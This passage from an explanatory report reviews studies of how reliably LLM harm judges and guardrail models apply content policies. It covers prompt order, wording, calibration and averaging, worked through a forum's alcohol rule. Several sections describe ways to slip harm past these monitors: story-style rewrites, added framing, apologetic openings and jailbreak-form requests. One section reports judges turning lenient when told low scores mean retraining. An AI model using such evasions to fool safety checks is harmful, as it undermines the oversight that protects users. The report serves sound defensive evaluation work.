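The scores are low partly because a judge has to get every rule in the list right. A judge that is right about each rule 96 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 16 right in 0.96¹⁶, or 52 per cent, of cases. By the same calculation, GPT-5.5's scores with the whole policy correspond to about 96 per cent accuracy per rule on the first two kinds of policy and 94 per cent on the third. Much of its decline therefore comes from having more rules to check, although invented concepts did raise the error rate per rule. For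 gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the equivalent figures are 94, 87 and 83 per cent, so its accuracy per rule fell considerably.

Most of that decline disappeared on the second kind of policy when gpt-oss-safeguard judged one rule at a time and was given the relevant parts of the policy. The model could apply most of the rules but had trouble working through all of them together. This suggests that the forum could use two prompts, one to check whether a post helps someone to hurt people or break the law and another to check only whether it mentions alcohol. The software would flag the post if either answer is yes. The alcohol question would then resemble the ball-sports test, which most judges passed. This design requires two calls to the model for every post.

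The errors also suggest how to word a rule. With separate rules, models often reacted to a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker had denied it. With exceptions, they often applied one because a phrase resembled its condition, even though the rest of the conversation showed that it did not apply. The forum's rule avoids both problems because any mention of alcohol counts. If the operator later exempts cooking, the question about wine with roast lamb becomes a hard case, and the operator will need to state in the prompt whether a drink served with food counts as cooking.

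Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, tried to train guardrail models in a way that required them to read the policy. The models judge records of AI agents under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Some training examples repeat the same record under a changed policy, so that an action is allowed in one example and forbidden in the next. A model cannot get both right by remembering which actions are usually harmful. In the fine-tuning by Mishra and colleagues, by contrast, each kind of text always had the same label, so the model could ignore the definitions. Other *AdaGuard* examples change the order of the rules or their identifiers without changing their meaning, which should teach the model to disregard such details.

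AdaGuard's 4-billion-parameter model began as Qwen3Guard, which its developers had trained on general safety categories. Further training raised its accuracy from 59.0 to 89.3 per cent on the AdaGuard team's own test, and from 51.6 to 71.8 per cent on DynaBench, a test by the makers of the rival model DynaGuard. The original Qwen3Guard had caught fewer than 2 per cent of the violations on DynaBench, whose rules include some unrelated to harm, such as a ban on emojis. The AdaGuard team changed both the data and the training method, so the changed policies may not account for all of the improvement.

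DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.1 per cent on DynaBench but only 64.1 per cent on the AdaGuard test. On *SafePyramid*, even when it judged one rule at a time, it produced a fully correct list in 6.5 per cent of cases with separate rules. Evidently, a judge trained to read policies may still misread some kinds of policy. Before relying on such a judge, the forum's operator should test it on a few dozen posts about alcohol, with and without the alcohol rule in the prompt.

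## Order, layout and wording of the prompt

The forum's operator could move the wine example to the end of the prompt, put the rule below the examples, or write "Determine whether" in place of "Decide whether". None of these changes alters the policy or any label, so a judge that followed only those would give the same verdicts. If more verdicts flip than the noise floor explains, the judge is reacting to the prompt's order, layout or wording.

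### The order of the examples

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) drew attention to how much a model's accuracy can depend on the order of its examples in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*. Four examples can be ordered in 24 ways, and eight in 40,320. An operator who writes a prompt picks one of these orders, usually without thinking about it.

Wu and colleagues measured how the order of examples affects Mistral-7B's F1 score on illicit advertising. They repeatedly shuffled a fixed set of examples, and the table gives the standard deviation of the score across orders.

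| Number of examples | Illicit or benign | 13 categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.031 | about 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.048 | about 0.018 |
| 16 | 0.015 | about 0.018 |
| 64 | 0.006 | 0.016 |

In Wu and colleagues' test of one small model, two random orders of eight examples would typically give F1 scores about 0.05 apart. Alloula and colleagues, who used other models and texts, found that correct examples added only 0.02 or 0.03 on their two request datasets. An operator who compares prompts with and without examples, but tries only one order, could therefore mistake the effect of a lucky order for a benefit of the examples. With 64 examples, order hardly mattered on the yes-or-no question in Wu and colleagues' test, but all their figures may be different for a large judge.

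Sorting examples by label can lower accuracy even in a long prompt. When Wu and colleagues grouped the examples by label, accuracy was lower than with a mixed order once the prompt had 32 or more examples. The label nearest the test text also had a disproportionate influence. Ending on illicit examples substantially raised the false positive rate, while ending on benign ones lowered it at the risk of missing illicit texts. A forum could easily make this mistake by pasting examples from a spreadsheet sorted by label.

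Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, had already found that models favour labels that appear often near the end of the prompt. Kossen and colleagues found that models also favour whichever labelling rule comes later. They gave a model three prompts, each with equal numbers of examples with the usual labels and with swapped labels. One prompt put the usual labels first, another put the swapped labels first, and the third alternated between them. A learner that weighted every example equally would make the same predictions after all three. On almost all tasks the model's predictions differed, and when the two kinds of label were in separate blocks, the predictions leaned towards the rule that came last.

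This affects a forum that changes its policy, because whichever examples come last, those of the old rule or the new one, will probably count for more. Deleting the old examples is safer than adding the new ones above or below them.

The last example in the forum's original prompt is the lamb post, labelled SAFE, which may push the verdict on the home-brewing question towards SAFE. Reversing the four examples would put the lock-picking post, labelled UNSAFE, last. If reversing the order changes the verdict on a post, the judge's verdict on that post is unreliable.

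### Layout and the reading of the answer

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) studied features such as separators, spacing and capitalization. They reported that accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats of the same prompt.

A later paper, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), traces much of this variation to the way programs score the answers. It tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates that varied in wording, answer-option format and how they requested a reply. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28, when a program compared the probabilities of the options. When another language model compared Gemma-2's written answers with the answer key, the standard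 deviation fell to 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, a program that could recognise equivalent expressions gave similarly stable scores, so the improvement did not depend on using a language model to read the answers.

Harm judges can have the same problem, because software often reads their verdicts from label probabilities. If a new layout makes a model likely to begin its reply with "This post", SAFE might have a probability of 0.02 and UNSAFE 0.01. The software would record SAFE, although the two labels together have only 3 per cent of the probability. An operator can detect this by recording the total probability of the permitted labels. If the total is low, the software should let the model write its reply and read the label from that.

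Better scoring does not remove the whole effect. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. At least one template changed whether the answer was correct for 27 per cent of the questions overall, and for 48 per cent of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond. Gains on some questions presumably cancelled losses on others, which would keep average accuracy steady.

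Hua and colleagues also changed only the prompts of the models they were testing. The model that scored the answers had a fixed prompt and a correct answer to compare them with, whereas a harm judge has no correct answer to use. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, object that moving the scoring to a judge leaves open how much the judge's verdicts depend on its prompt.

They also found that the software around a judge had a large effect on its consistency. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that normally lets a model carry out tasks, which sent it items in batches of fifty. Agreement between identical runs fell from 100 to 91 per cent on yes-or-no questions about facts, and from 99.8 to 68.4 per cent on ratings from 1 to 5. The harness also gave no control over the randomness setting, so batching may not be the cause. Still, a forum that plans to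 judge posts in batches should measure the noise floor in batches too.

### Twelve wordings of one safety prompt

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) is the most detailed test of how prompt wording affects harm judges. Six target models each replied once to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then assessed every reply with 12 different prompts, giving about 28,800 verdicts.

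All 12 prompts used the same definition. A reply was harmful if it gave specific, actionable information that would enable the harmful behaviour. The prompts differed in three ways:

- Half told the judge to break the reply into separate claims and assess each one, and half asked for a single overall verdict.
- Half described the judge as an experienced safety expert, and half used neutral language.
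- Each of the four resulting combinations had three versions with different wording.

The table shows the percentage of replies that the judge called harmful. The last column gives the largest difference between versions of the same combination, which isolates the effect of rewording. Rounding explains small mismatches.

| Target model | Lowest | Highest | Difference over all 12 prompts | Largest difference from rewording alone |
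| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3 | 37.5 | 24.2 | 20.1 |
| GLM-5 | 7.9 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 21.9 | 17.1 | 13.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 10.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2 | 5.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

For DeepSeek V3, the 95 per cent interval is 20.4 to 28.7 points for the overall difference and 16.4 to 24.0 points for rewording alone. Both are differences between the highest and lowest results. Two of the 12 prompts picked at random would differ by about 10 points, which is still a lot for a benchmark that reports a single figure.

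Rewording the prompts had more effect than the deliberate changes. The average harmful rate was 13.6 per cent for prompts that asked for one overall verdict and 10.7 per cent for those that went claim by claim. It was 12.9 per cent for neutral prompts and 11.4 per cent for expert ones. The third version of each combination usually gave the highest rate. With the neutral, claim-by-claim prompts, DeepSeek V3's harmful rate was 21.1 per cent for version one, which began "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using claim-level decomposition", and 35.1 per cent for version three, which began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses for harmful content at the claim level".

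This sentence alone seems unlikely to have caused a difference of 14 points. Zhang prints these opening instructions in full but only summarises the message that followed them, so the cause may be in the rest of the prompt. If one version stated the definition slightly more strictly, the judge's verdicts should have changed. Random noise is a less likely explanation. Zhang ran each prompt only once, so the study does not measure how much verdicts vary between runs, but even if 5 per cent of verdicts flipped at random, the rate could not move by more than 5 points.

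The type of harm made a great difference:

| Category | Requests | Difference over all 12 prompts (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright | 100 | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 5.4 |
| Chemical and biological | 56 | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 3.5 |
| Illegal activities | 65 | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0 |

Copyright requests seem to account for most of the instability. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, so a change of 39.6 points in that category would move the total by 9.9 points. The average harmful rate over the six models moved by about 12 points between the lowest and highest prompts. This comparison is rough because the category averages do not quite add up to the overall rates. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether replies to copyright requests are harmful. The definition also fits these replies poorly, since one that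 reproduces a song's lyrics hardly contains "actionable information" but gives the user exactly what they asked for. Small differences in wording can change the verdict when the definition leaves such a gap.

The judge was much steadier on the other categories. The harassment result is not very informative, however, because the judge found no harmful replies in that category with any prompt.

Wording also affected which target models looked safest, though less than the changes in the rates suggest. Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

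tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Six models form 15 pairs. The mean tau was 0.89, so on average two prompts ordered less than one pair differently. The models in these pairs mostly had similar harmful rates. Under one prompt, the rate was 15.0 per cent for GLM-5 and 16.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while under another the rates were 26.6 and 19.4. When Zhang redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times, the order of this pair depended on the prompt in 83.6 per cent of the samples. DeepSeek V3 was reliably the least safe. MiniMax M2 changed places with GPT-4.1 in 51.5 per cent of the samples, although Zhang also calls its place as the safest model stable.

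In a further test, Zhang divided the 12 prompts among three judges, and the mean tau fell to 0.74. Because each judge received different prompts, the test cannot separate the effect of the judge from that of the wording. Neither test included human labels, so the study shows how much the prompts disagree but not which is most accurate.

### Other tests of rewording

Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) report a seemingly more reassuring result in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, a paper on safety training. Their judge, GPT-4o, scored each output's harm from 0 to 1. They reworded the judge's prompt and compared the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.91 when the judge saw only the final reply, 0.67 when it also saw the model's reasoning, and 0.58 when it saw only the reasoning. Hu and colleagues call this consistent behaviour.

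Only the first figure supports that description well. A correlation of 0.67 means the scores under one wording account for about 45 per cent of the variation under the other, and 0.58 means about a third. The paper gives neither the number of outputs nor a noise floor, so some of the disagreement may be chance.

Even a high correlation would not contradict Zhang's results. If a new wording added 0.2 to every score, the correlation between the old and new scores would be 1, but outputs that had scored between 0.3 and 0.5 would now reach a cut-off of 0.5. Correlation measures whether the judge puts outputs in the same order, but the harmful rate also depends on where the scores lie relative to the cut-off. Zhang's results are therefore compatible with a judge that ranks outputs consistently but becomes stricter or more lenient depending on the wording.

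Bellibatlu and colleagues did measure the noise floor. They gave 25 judges 880 items, none of them about harm, and used two wordings for each item. One pair was "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", both with the answers YES and NO. They also repeated prompts unchanged and calculated

cost of rewording = agreement between identical prompts − agreement between the two wordings

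The average drop was 5.7 points on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the better of two replies and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant of two passages. It was 18.1 points on rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the five ratings into high and low, the drop shrank to 7.4 points, so most of the extra instability came from the wider scale. A forum that only decides whether to remove posts is probably better off with two labels.

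Judges from the same company tend to react alike, so 25 judges provide less evidence than 25 independent tests would. After the researchers allowed for this, only the losses on factual accuracy and coherence clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest effect they considered important in practice. Newer models were not always more stable. On factual accuracy, an older Gemini Flash model lost 10.0 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 1.6, but the fairly recent Llama 4 Scout lost 10.2. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

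Subtracting the noise can also hide a real effect. Suppose a judge labels a post UNSAFE with probability p under one wording and q under another. With two labels, the expected flip rate for that post after subtracting the noise is (p − q)². If the new wording raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.7, the judge will flag such posts 20 percentage points more often, but the corrected flip rate will be only 4 per cent. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results for judges whose repeated verdicts match less than 90 per cent of the time. An operator should look at the change in the share of flagged posts as well as the flip rate.

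Telling a judge the consequences of its verdict can also influence it. *Context Over Content* describes an experiment in which three judges assessed 1,520 responses. The judges were more lenient towards the same responses when the prompt included a short statement about what low scores would mean for the model under assessment, such as retraining. The forum's prompt should therefore leave out remarks such as "members whose posts are UNSAFE will lose their accounts".

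### Asking whether a text is toxic or non-toxic

An operator can ask whether a post breaks the rules or whether it follows them. A consistent judge would answer yes to one question and no to the other. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested 14 judges with such pairs. For toxicity, the questions were whether a text is "toxic" and whether it is "non-toxic", and the judge had to reason step by step before answering. The measure of contradiction was

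inconsistency = (texts with yes to both + texts with no to both) ÷ all texts

The table gives the inconsistency in per cent for eight of the judges. The toxicity test used 1,000 online comments, and the truthfulness test used 1,000 answers to questions. In the jailbreak test, the judges decided whether each of 300 replies gave usable help with a forbidden goal.

| Judge | Toxicity | Jailbreak | Truthfulness |
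| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2.1 | 10.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.2 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 5.5 | 10.2 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.2 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4 | 41.1 | 23.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.8 | 11.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.9 | 12.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.0 | 53.7 | 67.0 |

Random answers would give an inconsistency rate of 50 per cent. Small models were often near or above that. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was inconsistent on most of the toxicity items, but the 7-billion-parameter model was inconsistent on only 5.7 per cent. The large models were fairly consistent on toxicity and less so on jailbreaks. Random variation between runs explains little of the inconsistency, at least for GPT-5-mini. Its verdicts differed across three identical runs on 0.8 per cent of items, while its average inconsistency over all the tasks was 5.7 per cent.

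The contradictions varied by developer. Llama models more often answered yes to both questions, and OpenAI's models more often answered no to both. Based on the reported figures, GPT-5 answered no to both nearly four times as often as it answered yes to both. A judge with that tendency would miss more harm when asked whether a post is toxic and raise more false alarms when asked whether it is non-toxic.

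Some of these contradictions may be legitimate. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) notes that if two phrasings can reasonably mean different things, different answers do not prove a failure. A mildly rude comment might be neither toxic nor what most people would call "non-toxic", so answering no to both questions could be sensible. The jailbreak questions also allow some difference in meaning, since one was whether a reply "provided" concrete guidance and the other was whether it "avoided" it.

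However, GPT-5's explanations are hard to defend. One reply outlined a plan to steal from a charity. GPT-5 said no when asked whether the reply provided guidance, because it was too vague, but also said no when asked whether the reply avoided guidance, because it described a specific tactic. A clearer question would not settle whether the reply was vague or specific.

The forum could ask the judge both questions and send contradictory answers to a moderator. At GPT-5's rate on toxicity, the moderator would get about four of the 200 test posts. Consistent answers can still be wrong. For example, a judge that did not apply the alcohol rule would classify the home-brewing question as following the rules and also as not breaking them.

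### Contextual calibration

If a prompt pushes every post towards the same label, an operator can measure the push and remove it. Zhao and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2021, called contextual calibration. The idea is to give the judge an input with no content. Any preference it then shows must come from the prompt or from the model's own habits. With the forum's judge, the method would work like this:

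1. Keep the whole prompt but leave the final post empty, or replace it with "N/A". Suppose the judge gives UNSAFE a probability of 0.7 and SAFE 0.3.
2. Run the same prompt with a real post. Suppose UNSAFE gets 0.6 and SAFE 0.4, so the uncorrected verdict is UNSAFE.
3. Divide each probability by the one for the empty input. This gives 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 0.86 for UNSAFE and 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 1.33 for SAFE.
4. Divide each result by their sum, 2.19, so that they add up to 1 again. UNSAFE is now 0.39 and SAFE 0.61, and the verdict becomes SAFE.

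The judge was less likely to answer UNSAFE with the real post than with no post at all, and the corrected verdict reflects that. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities over several empty inputs because any single one might have its own effect. The method needs no labelled posts, and the operator repeats the first step only when the prompt or the model changes.

With two labels, the calculation is equivalent to moving the cut-off. If p is the probability of UNSAFE for the post and e the probability for the empty input, the corrected verdict is UNSAFE when

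p ÷ e > (1 − p) ÷ (1 − e), which simplifies to p > e

In the example, the threshold for flagging a post rises from a probability of 0.5 to 0.7. This can correct a general bias caused by the last label in the prompt or by strict wording.

Calibration cannot change the order in which the judge ranks posts. If the home-brewing question gets 0.2 and a rude but harmless complaint gets 0.5, no cut-off will flag the first and pass the second. Calibration therefore cannot make a judge follow the alcohol rule. It also cannot correct an effect that differs from post to post, as when a nearby wine example influences only the posts about drinks.

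Calibration has a further problem with harm judges. An empty post contains nothing harmful, so SAFE is the correct verdict under almost any policy, and a good judge might give it a probability of 0.05 for UNSAFE. Calibration would correct for this as if it were a bias towards SAFE, lowering the cut-off to 0.05. A post with a probability of only 0.10 would then get a corrected score of 0.68, and the forum would remove it. The method was designed for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, where an empty text favours neither label.

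An operator who has labelled posts can avoid this by choosing the cut-off that gives acceptable error rates on those posts. Both approaches require label probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. They are also less useful when a judge writes out its reasoning first, because the reasoning has often made one label almost certain before the judge gives it.

### Averaging over orders and wordings

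The alternative is to run several versions of the prompt and combine the results. If probabilities are available, averaging them keeps more information than a vote. Suppose three orders of the examples give a post probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90 for UNSAFE. A majority vote gives SAFE, while the average, 0.60, gives UNSAFE. Averaging over opposite questions, such as "Is this post harmful?" and "Is this post safe?", can also cancel a general tendency to answer yes, which raises the harm score under the first question and lowers it under the second.

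Running the same prompt repeatedly is not a substitute for varying its wording, because repetition averages out random noise but leaves the effect of the wording in place. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared pairs of replies to ten questions, 20 times with each of two equivalent prompts. Even after a majority vote over the repeated runs, the two prompts led to different winners on two questions for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini. The sample is tiny, but the reasoning applies generally.

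Running every combination of four orders and three wordings takes 12 calls to the model for each post, so a forum with 10,000 posts a day would need 120,000 calls a day. Bellibatlu and colleagues add that testing many prompts has to be repeated for each new judge.

The benefit is smaller than the number of calls suggests, because different versions of a prompt tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of r, then k versions are worth about

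k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite an estimate that nine leading judges from seven model families provide only about two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, 12 prompts would also be worth about two votes, and no number of prompts would be worth more than 2.3. Twelve prompts for a single model probably share even more of their errors than different models do.

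A longer prompt may reduce order effects more than averaging over several orders of a short prompt, at a similar cost. Judging a post with eight different orders of eight examples means processing 64 examples. If the order effects were independent, averaging would reduce the standard deviation that Wu and colleagues found from 0.048 to about 0.017. One prompt with 64 examples had a standard deviation of 0.006 and needs only one call, but it requires 56 more labelled posts.

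The forum can make fewer calls by running two prompts on every post, with the examples in opposite orders and the instruction worded differently, and running more versions or asking a moderator only when the two verdicts differ. If they differ on 5 per cent of posts and the forum then runs ten more versions, the average is 2.5 calls per post instead of 12. This misses the posts on which both prompts give the same wrong verdict, but the full set of 12 would probably get many of those wrong too.

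Averaging is least useful where the policy is unclear. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate averages 26 per cent over Zhang's 12 prompts. If results differ between prompts mainly because of copyright, that average mixes two readings of the definition, only one of which counts reproduced text as harmful. A benchmark's designers would do better to choose one reading and state it in the prompt. Similarly, if the forum's prompts give different results mostly on recipes that contain wine vinegar, the operator should add a line stating whether vinegar counts as alcohol.

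## When the style of the judged text changes the verdict

The post being judged is also part of the prompt, and the operator can't control how its author writes. A member could use a polite sentence, a rude one or a long anecdote about a grandfather's cellar to ask how to ferment ale. All three versions are UNSAFE under the forum's rule, so a judge that followed the rule would label them alike, but a judge that associates harm with a certain tone might label them differently.

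### The same content as a list, a news report or a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four open models trained to detect harmful replies. They took 100 model replies, half of them harmful, and had another language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human annotators labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels. They agreed with the original labels on all the lists and stories and on 99 per cent of the news reports.

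The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each judge missed.

| Judge | Original | List | News report | Story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 18 of the 50 harmful stories, compared with 6 of the original replies, so its false negative rate rose by 0.24. Differences of 0.02 mean little, because they come from a single reply.

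The three judges that missed more harm in stories also raised fewer false alarms on them, so the narrative style made them more lenient in general. Llama Guard 3 became slightly stricter with stories. A lower cut-off would not correct the leniency on a forum, because it would cause false alarms on posts that are not stories.

The human check shows that the correct labels stayed the same, but a story could still describe a harmful method less precisely than the original reply did. Some of the missed stories may therefore have been closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless.

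### Apologies, and whether larger judges are steadier

Researchers also use judges to decide which of two replies is safer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges on this task, with replies to 576 requests about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. In one test, they paired each reply with a copy that differed only in having an apologetic opening. The correct answer was a tie. They measured

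net preference = share of pairs in which the apologetic copy wins − share in which the original wins

GPT-4 Turbo rated the apologetic copy safer almost every time, with a net preference of 98 per cent. For eight other judges, the net preference was between 39 and 83 per cent. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and the smaller Command R preferred the version without the apology.

The 98 per cent figure exaggerates the effect on ordinary comparisons. When two replies differ only in an apology, even a weak preference for apologies can decide every pair. In a more realistic test, the replies in each pair came from different models, and the researchers added the apology to all of one model's replies. This changed that model's win rate by at most 15 percentage points. A shift of that size could still turn a tie between two models into a 65 to 35 win.

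Longer wording changed win rates by less than 2.5 points. For most judges, the order of the two replies had a larger effect than apologies did. The table compares the larger and smaller judges from each developer. Positive numbers show a preference for the apology or for the first reply, and negative numbers show the opposite.

| Larger and smaller judge | Shift from apology (points) | Shift from order (points) |
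| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B and 8B | 6 and 12 | 18 and 4 |
| Command R Plus and Command R | 1 and −8 | 13 and 0 |
| Mistral Large and Mistral 8x7B | 1 and 5 | −12 and −1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku | 4 and 10 | −16 and −29 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 13 and 12 | −15 and −23 |

The larger judge was less affected by apologies in four of the five pairs but more affected by order in three, so size did not reliably predict how steady these models' verdicts were. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a clearer trend on LLMBar, a general benchmark. Among eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their verdicts much less often when the order changed (correlation −0.96). The stronger judges still showed some bias, though a measure of bias related to padded answers fell from 0.55 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to about 0.13 for a MiniMax model.

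Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily less affected by style. A judge can even agree with people because it relies on style. If rudeness predicts the label 80 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example, a judge that flagged every rude post and nothing else would be 80 per cent accurate, but it would pass every polite question about brewing.

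### Replies from other models and settings

Developers often validate a judge on one collection of texts and then use it on texts from other models. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn and colleagues (2026) tested how well four judges perform after this change: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The judges assessed replies from four open models, with 1 to 32 billion weights, to 100 HarmBench requests. Some requests were direct, and others took forms designed to get past the models' safety training. People labelled 6,642 of the replies on a scale from refusal to full compliance.

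On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did slightly better than guessing. Their average accuracy was 53 or 57 per cent (the paper gives both figures). With direct requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45 per cent on replies from Llama-3.1-8B to 58 per cent on those from Gemma-27B. It had scored 83 per cent on the original replies that Eiras and colleagues used, half of which were also harmful, so its accuracy fell by 25 to 38 points.

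Changing the cut-off would not have helped much. On Llama-3.1-8B's replies, JailJudge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 48 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on how the requests were presented, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

However, the way Schwinn and colleagues selected the replies probably explains much of the drop. To save labelling time, they included only replies that another automatic judge had flagged. People considered 1,437 of these, or 22 per cent, harmful. The selection removed most plain refusals, which are the easiest replies to judge. Suppose a judge correctly passes 80 plain refusals but wrongly flags half of 20 more difficult harmless replies. Its false positive rate is 10 per cent on all 100 replies but 50 per cent on the difficult ones alone.

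The labels also counted a reply as harmful if it tried to comply but gave instructions that would not work. A judge that looked for usable instructions would disagree with some of these labels even if it read the replies correctly. The results are therefore a warning about difficult cases, not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use. The difference between the two models' replies is better evidence that the source of a text matters, because both sets were selected in the same way.

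### Judges that barely moved

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, found that most judges were hardly affected by style. They tested eight judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, adding short framing texts (nine in all) without changing the replies themselves. The judges were a keyword filter, GPT-4o-mini with two different prompts, three other chat models, Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The flip rate covered only replies that a judge had labelled correctly before the framing was added.

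Framing that changed only the tone flipped 2.1 per cent of verdicts for GPT-4o-mini with its generic prompt, 1.7 per cent for Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6 per cent for the other language-model judges. Framing that also added a claim, for example about the purpose of the reply, flipped 6.2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 5.3 per cent for Llama Guard 4. The highest rates for a single framing text were 19.9 and 12.3 per cent respectively. The rate for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never exceeded 1.2 per cent, below its noise floor of 1.5 per cent.

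Some changes were improvements. Two of the tone-only texts each led Claude Haiku 4.5 to flag ten harmful replies it had previously missed, without causing it to miss any new ones.

GPT-4o-mini's worst flip rate fell from 19.9 to 1.7 per cent with a prompt to ignore tone, disclaimers and framing and look only for specific, convincing and actionable harmful content. The instruction about tone cannot fully explain the drop, because the generic prompt also included an instruction to judge the content and not the tone. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the shorter, content-only wording, but the two prompts also defined harm slightly differently. Repeating the generic prompt three times and taking the majority verdict lowered the rate only to 18.2 per cent.

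These results do not directly contradict those of Eiras and colleagues, who rewrote whole replies and tested different judges. The effect may depend on the kind of change. Llama Guard 3 was steady when the whole reply changed style, while Llama Guard 4 was one of the two language models most affected by added framing. Because the model version also differed, this comparison cannot isolate the cause.

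*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) also found that four general models were mostly steady on two safety benchmarks when the judged replies were lengthened, shortened, paraphrased or reformatted. The same models were less steady when they graded essays from 1 to 6. But the safety tests used only ten original replies per benchmark. A judge that changed none of ten verdicts could still have a true flip rate of up to about 26 per cent, because a judge with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of changing none (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

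### When style is evidence of harm

A verdict that changes with style is not always wrong. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 300 pieces of advice and automated decisions in ten ways. The texts covered subjects such as finance and hiring. Some versions were more formal or conversational, and others more confident or cautious. Six judges then decided whether each version was safe.

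Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on different versions agreed 84.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o-mini's 98.9 per cent. But Haiku scored much higher on Krippendorff's alpha, at 0.65 against 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict so often that assigning its labels at random would also have produced high agreement. A judge that almost never flags anything will have a low flip rate whether or not its verdicts depend on content.

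Some of the disagreement may also have been correct. "This fund is certain to suit you" has a more confident tone than "This fund may suit you", but it also makes a stronger claim, which could do more harm. The study had no human labels to distinguish justified changes in verdict from errors.

Whether a change of style should affect the verdict depends on the policy, as these invented examples show.

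| Original | New version | Policy | Should the verdict change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Your bread recipe failed. | Your bread recipe failed, you useless clown. | No insults | Yes |
| Your bread recipe failed. | Your bread recipe failed, you useless clown. | The forum's rule on injury, crime and alcohol | No |
| See you at your house at six! | I know where you live. See you at six. | No threats | Yes |
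| How do I brew ale? | How d'you go about brewin' ale, then? | The forum's rule on injury, crime and alcohol | No |

The jeering in the first example is the harm that the policy forbids, and the menacing tone in the third changes what the message means. A moderator would use the tone in both cases, and a judge that ignored it would make mistakes. So the instruction to ignore tone, which helped GPT-4o-mini, would be a bad one for a harassment policy.

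Dialect is different because it is not evidence of whether a person intends harm. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) tested three small models on statements in 60 language varieties, including ten English dialects, using a toxicity scale on which demeaning language and threats raised the score. The models were about as accurate on dialects as on the standard varieties, with consistency scores of 92 to 98 per cent. But they matched the human ratings only about half the time, so similar accuracy does not mean they judged either well. The consistency score also compares accuracy rather than individual verdicts, so it misses changes that cancel out.

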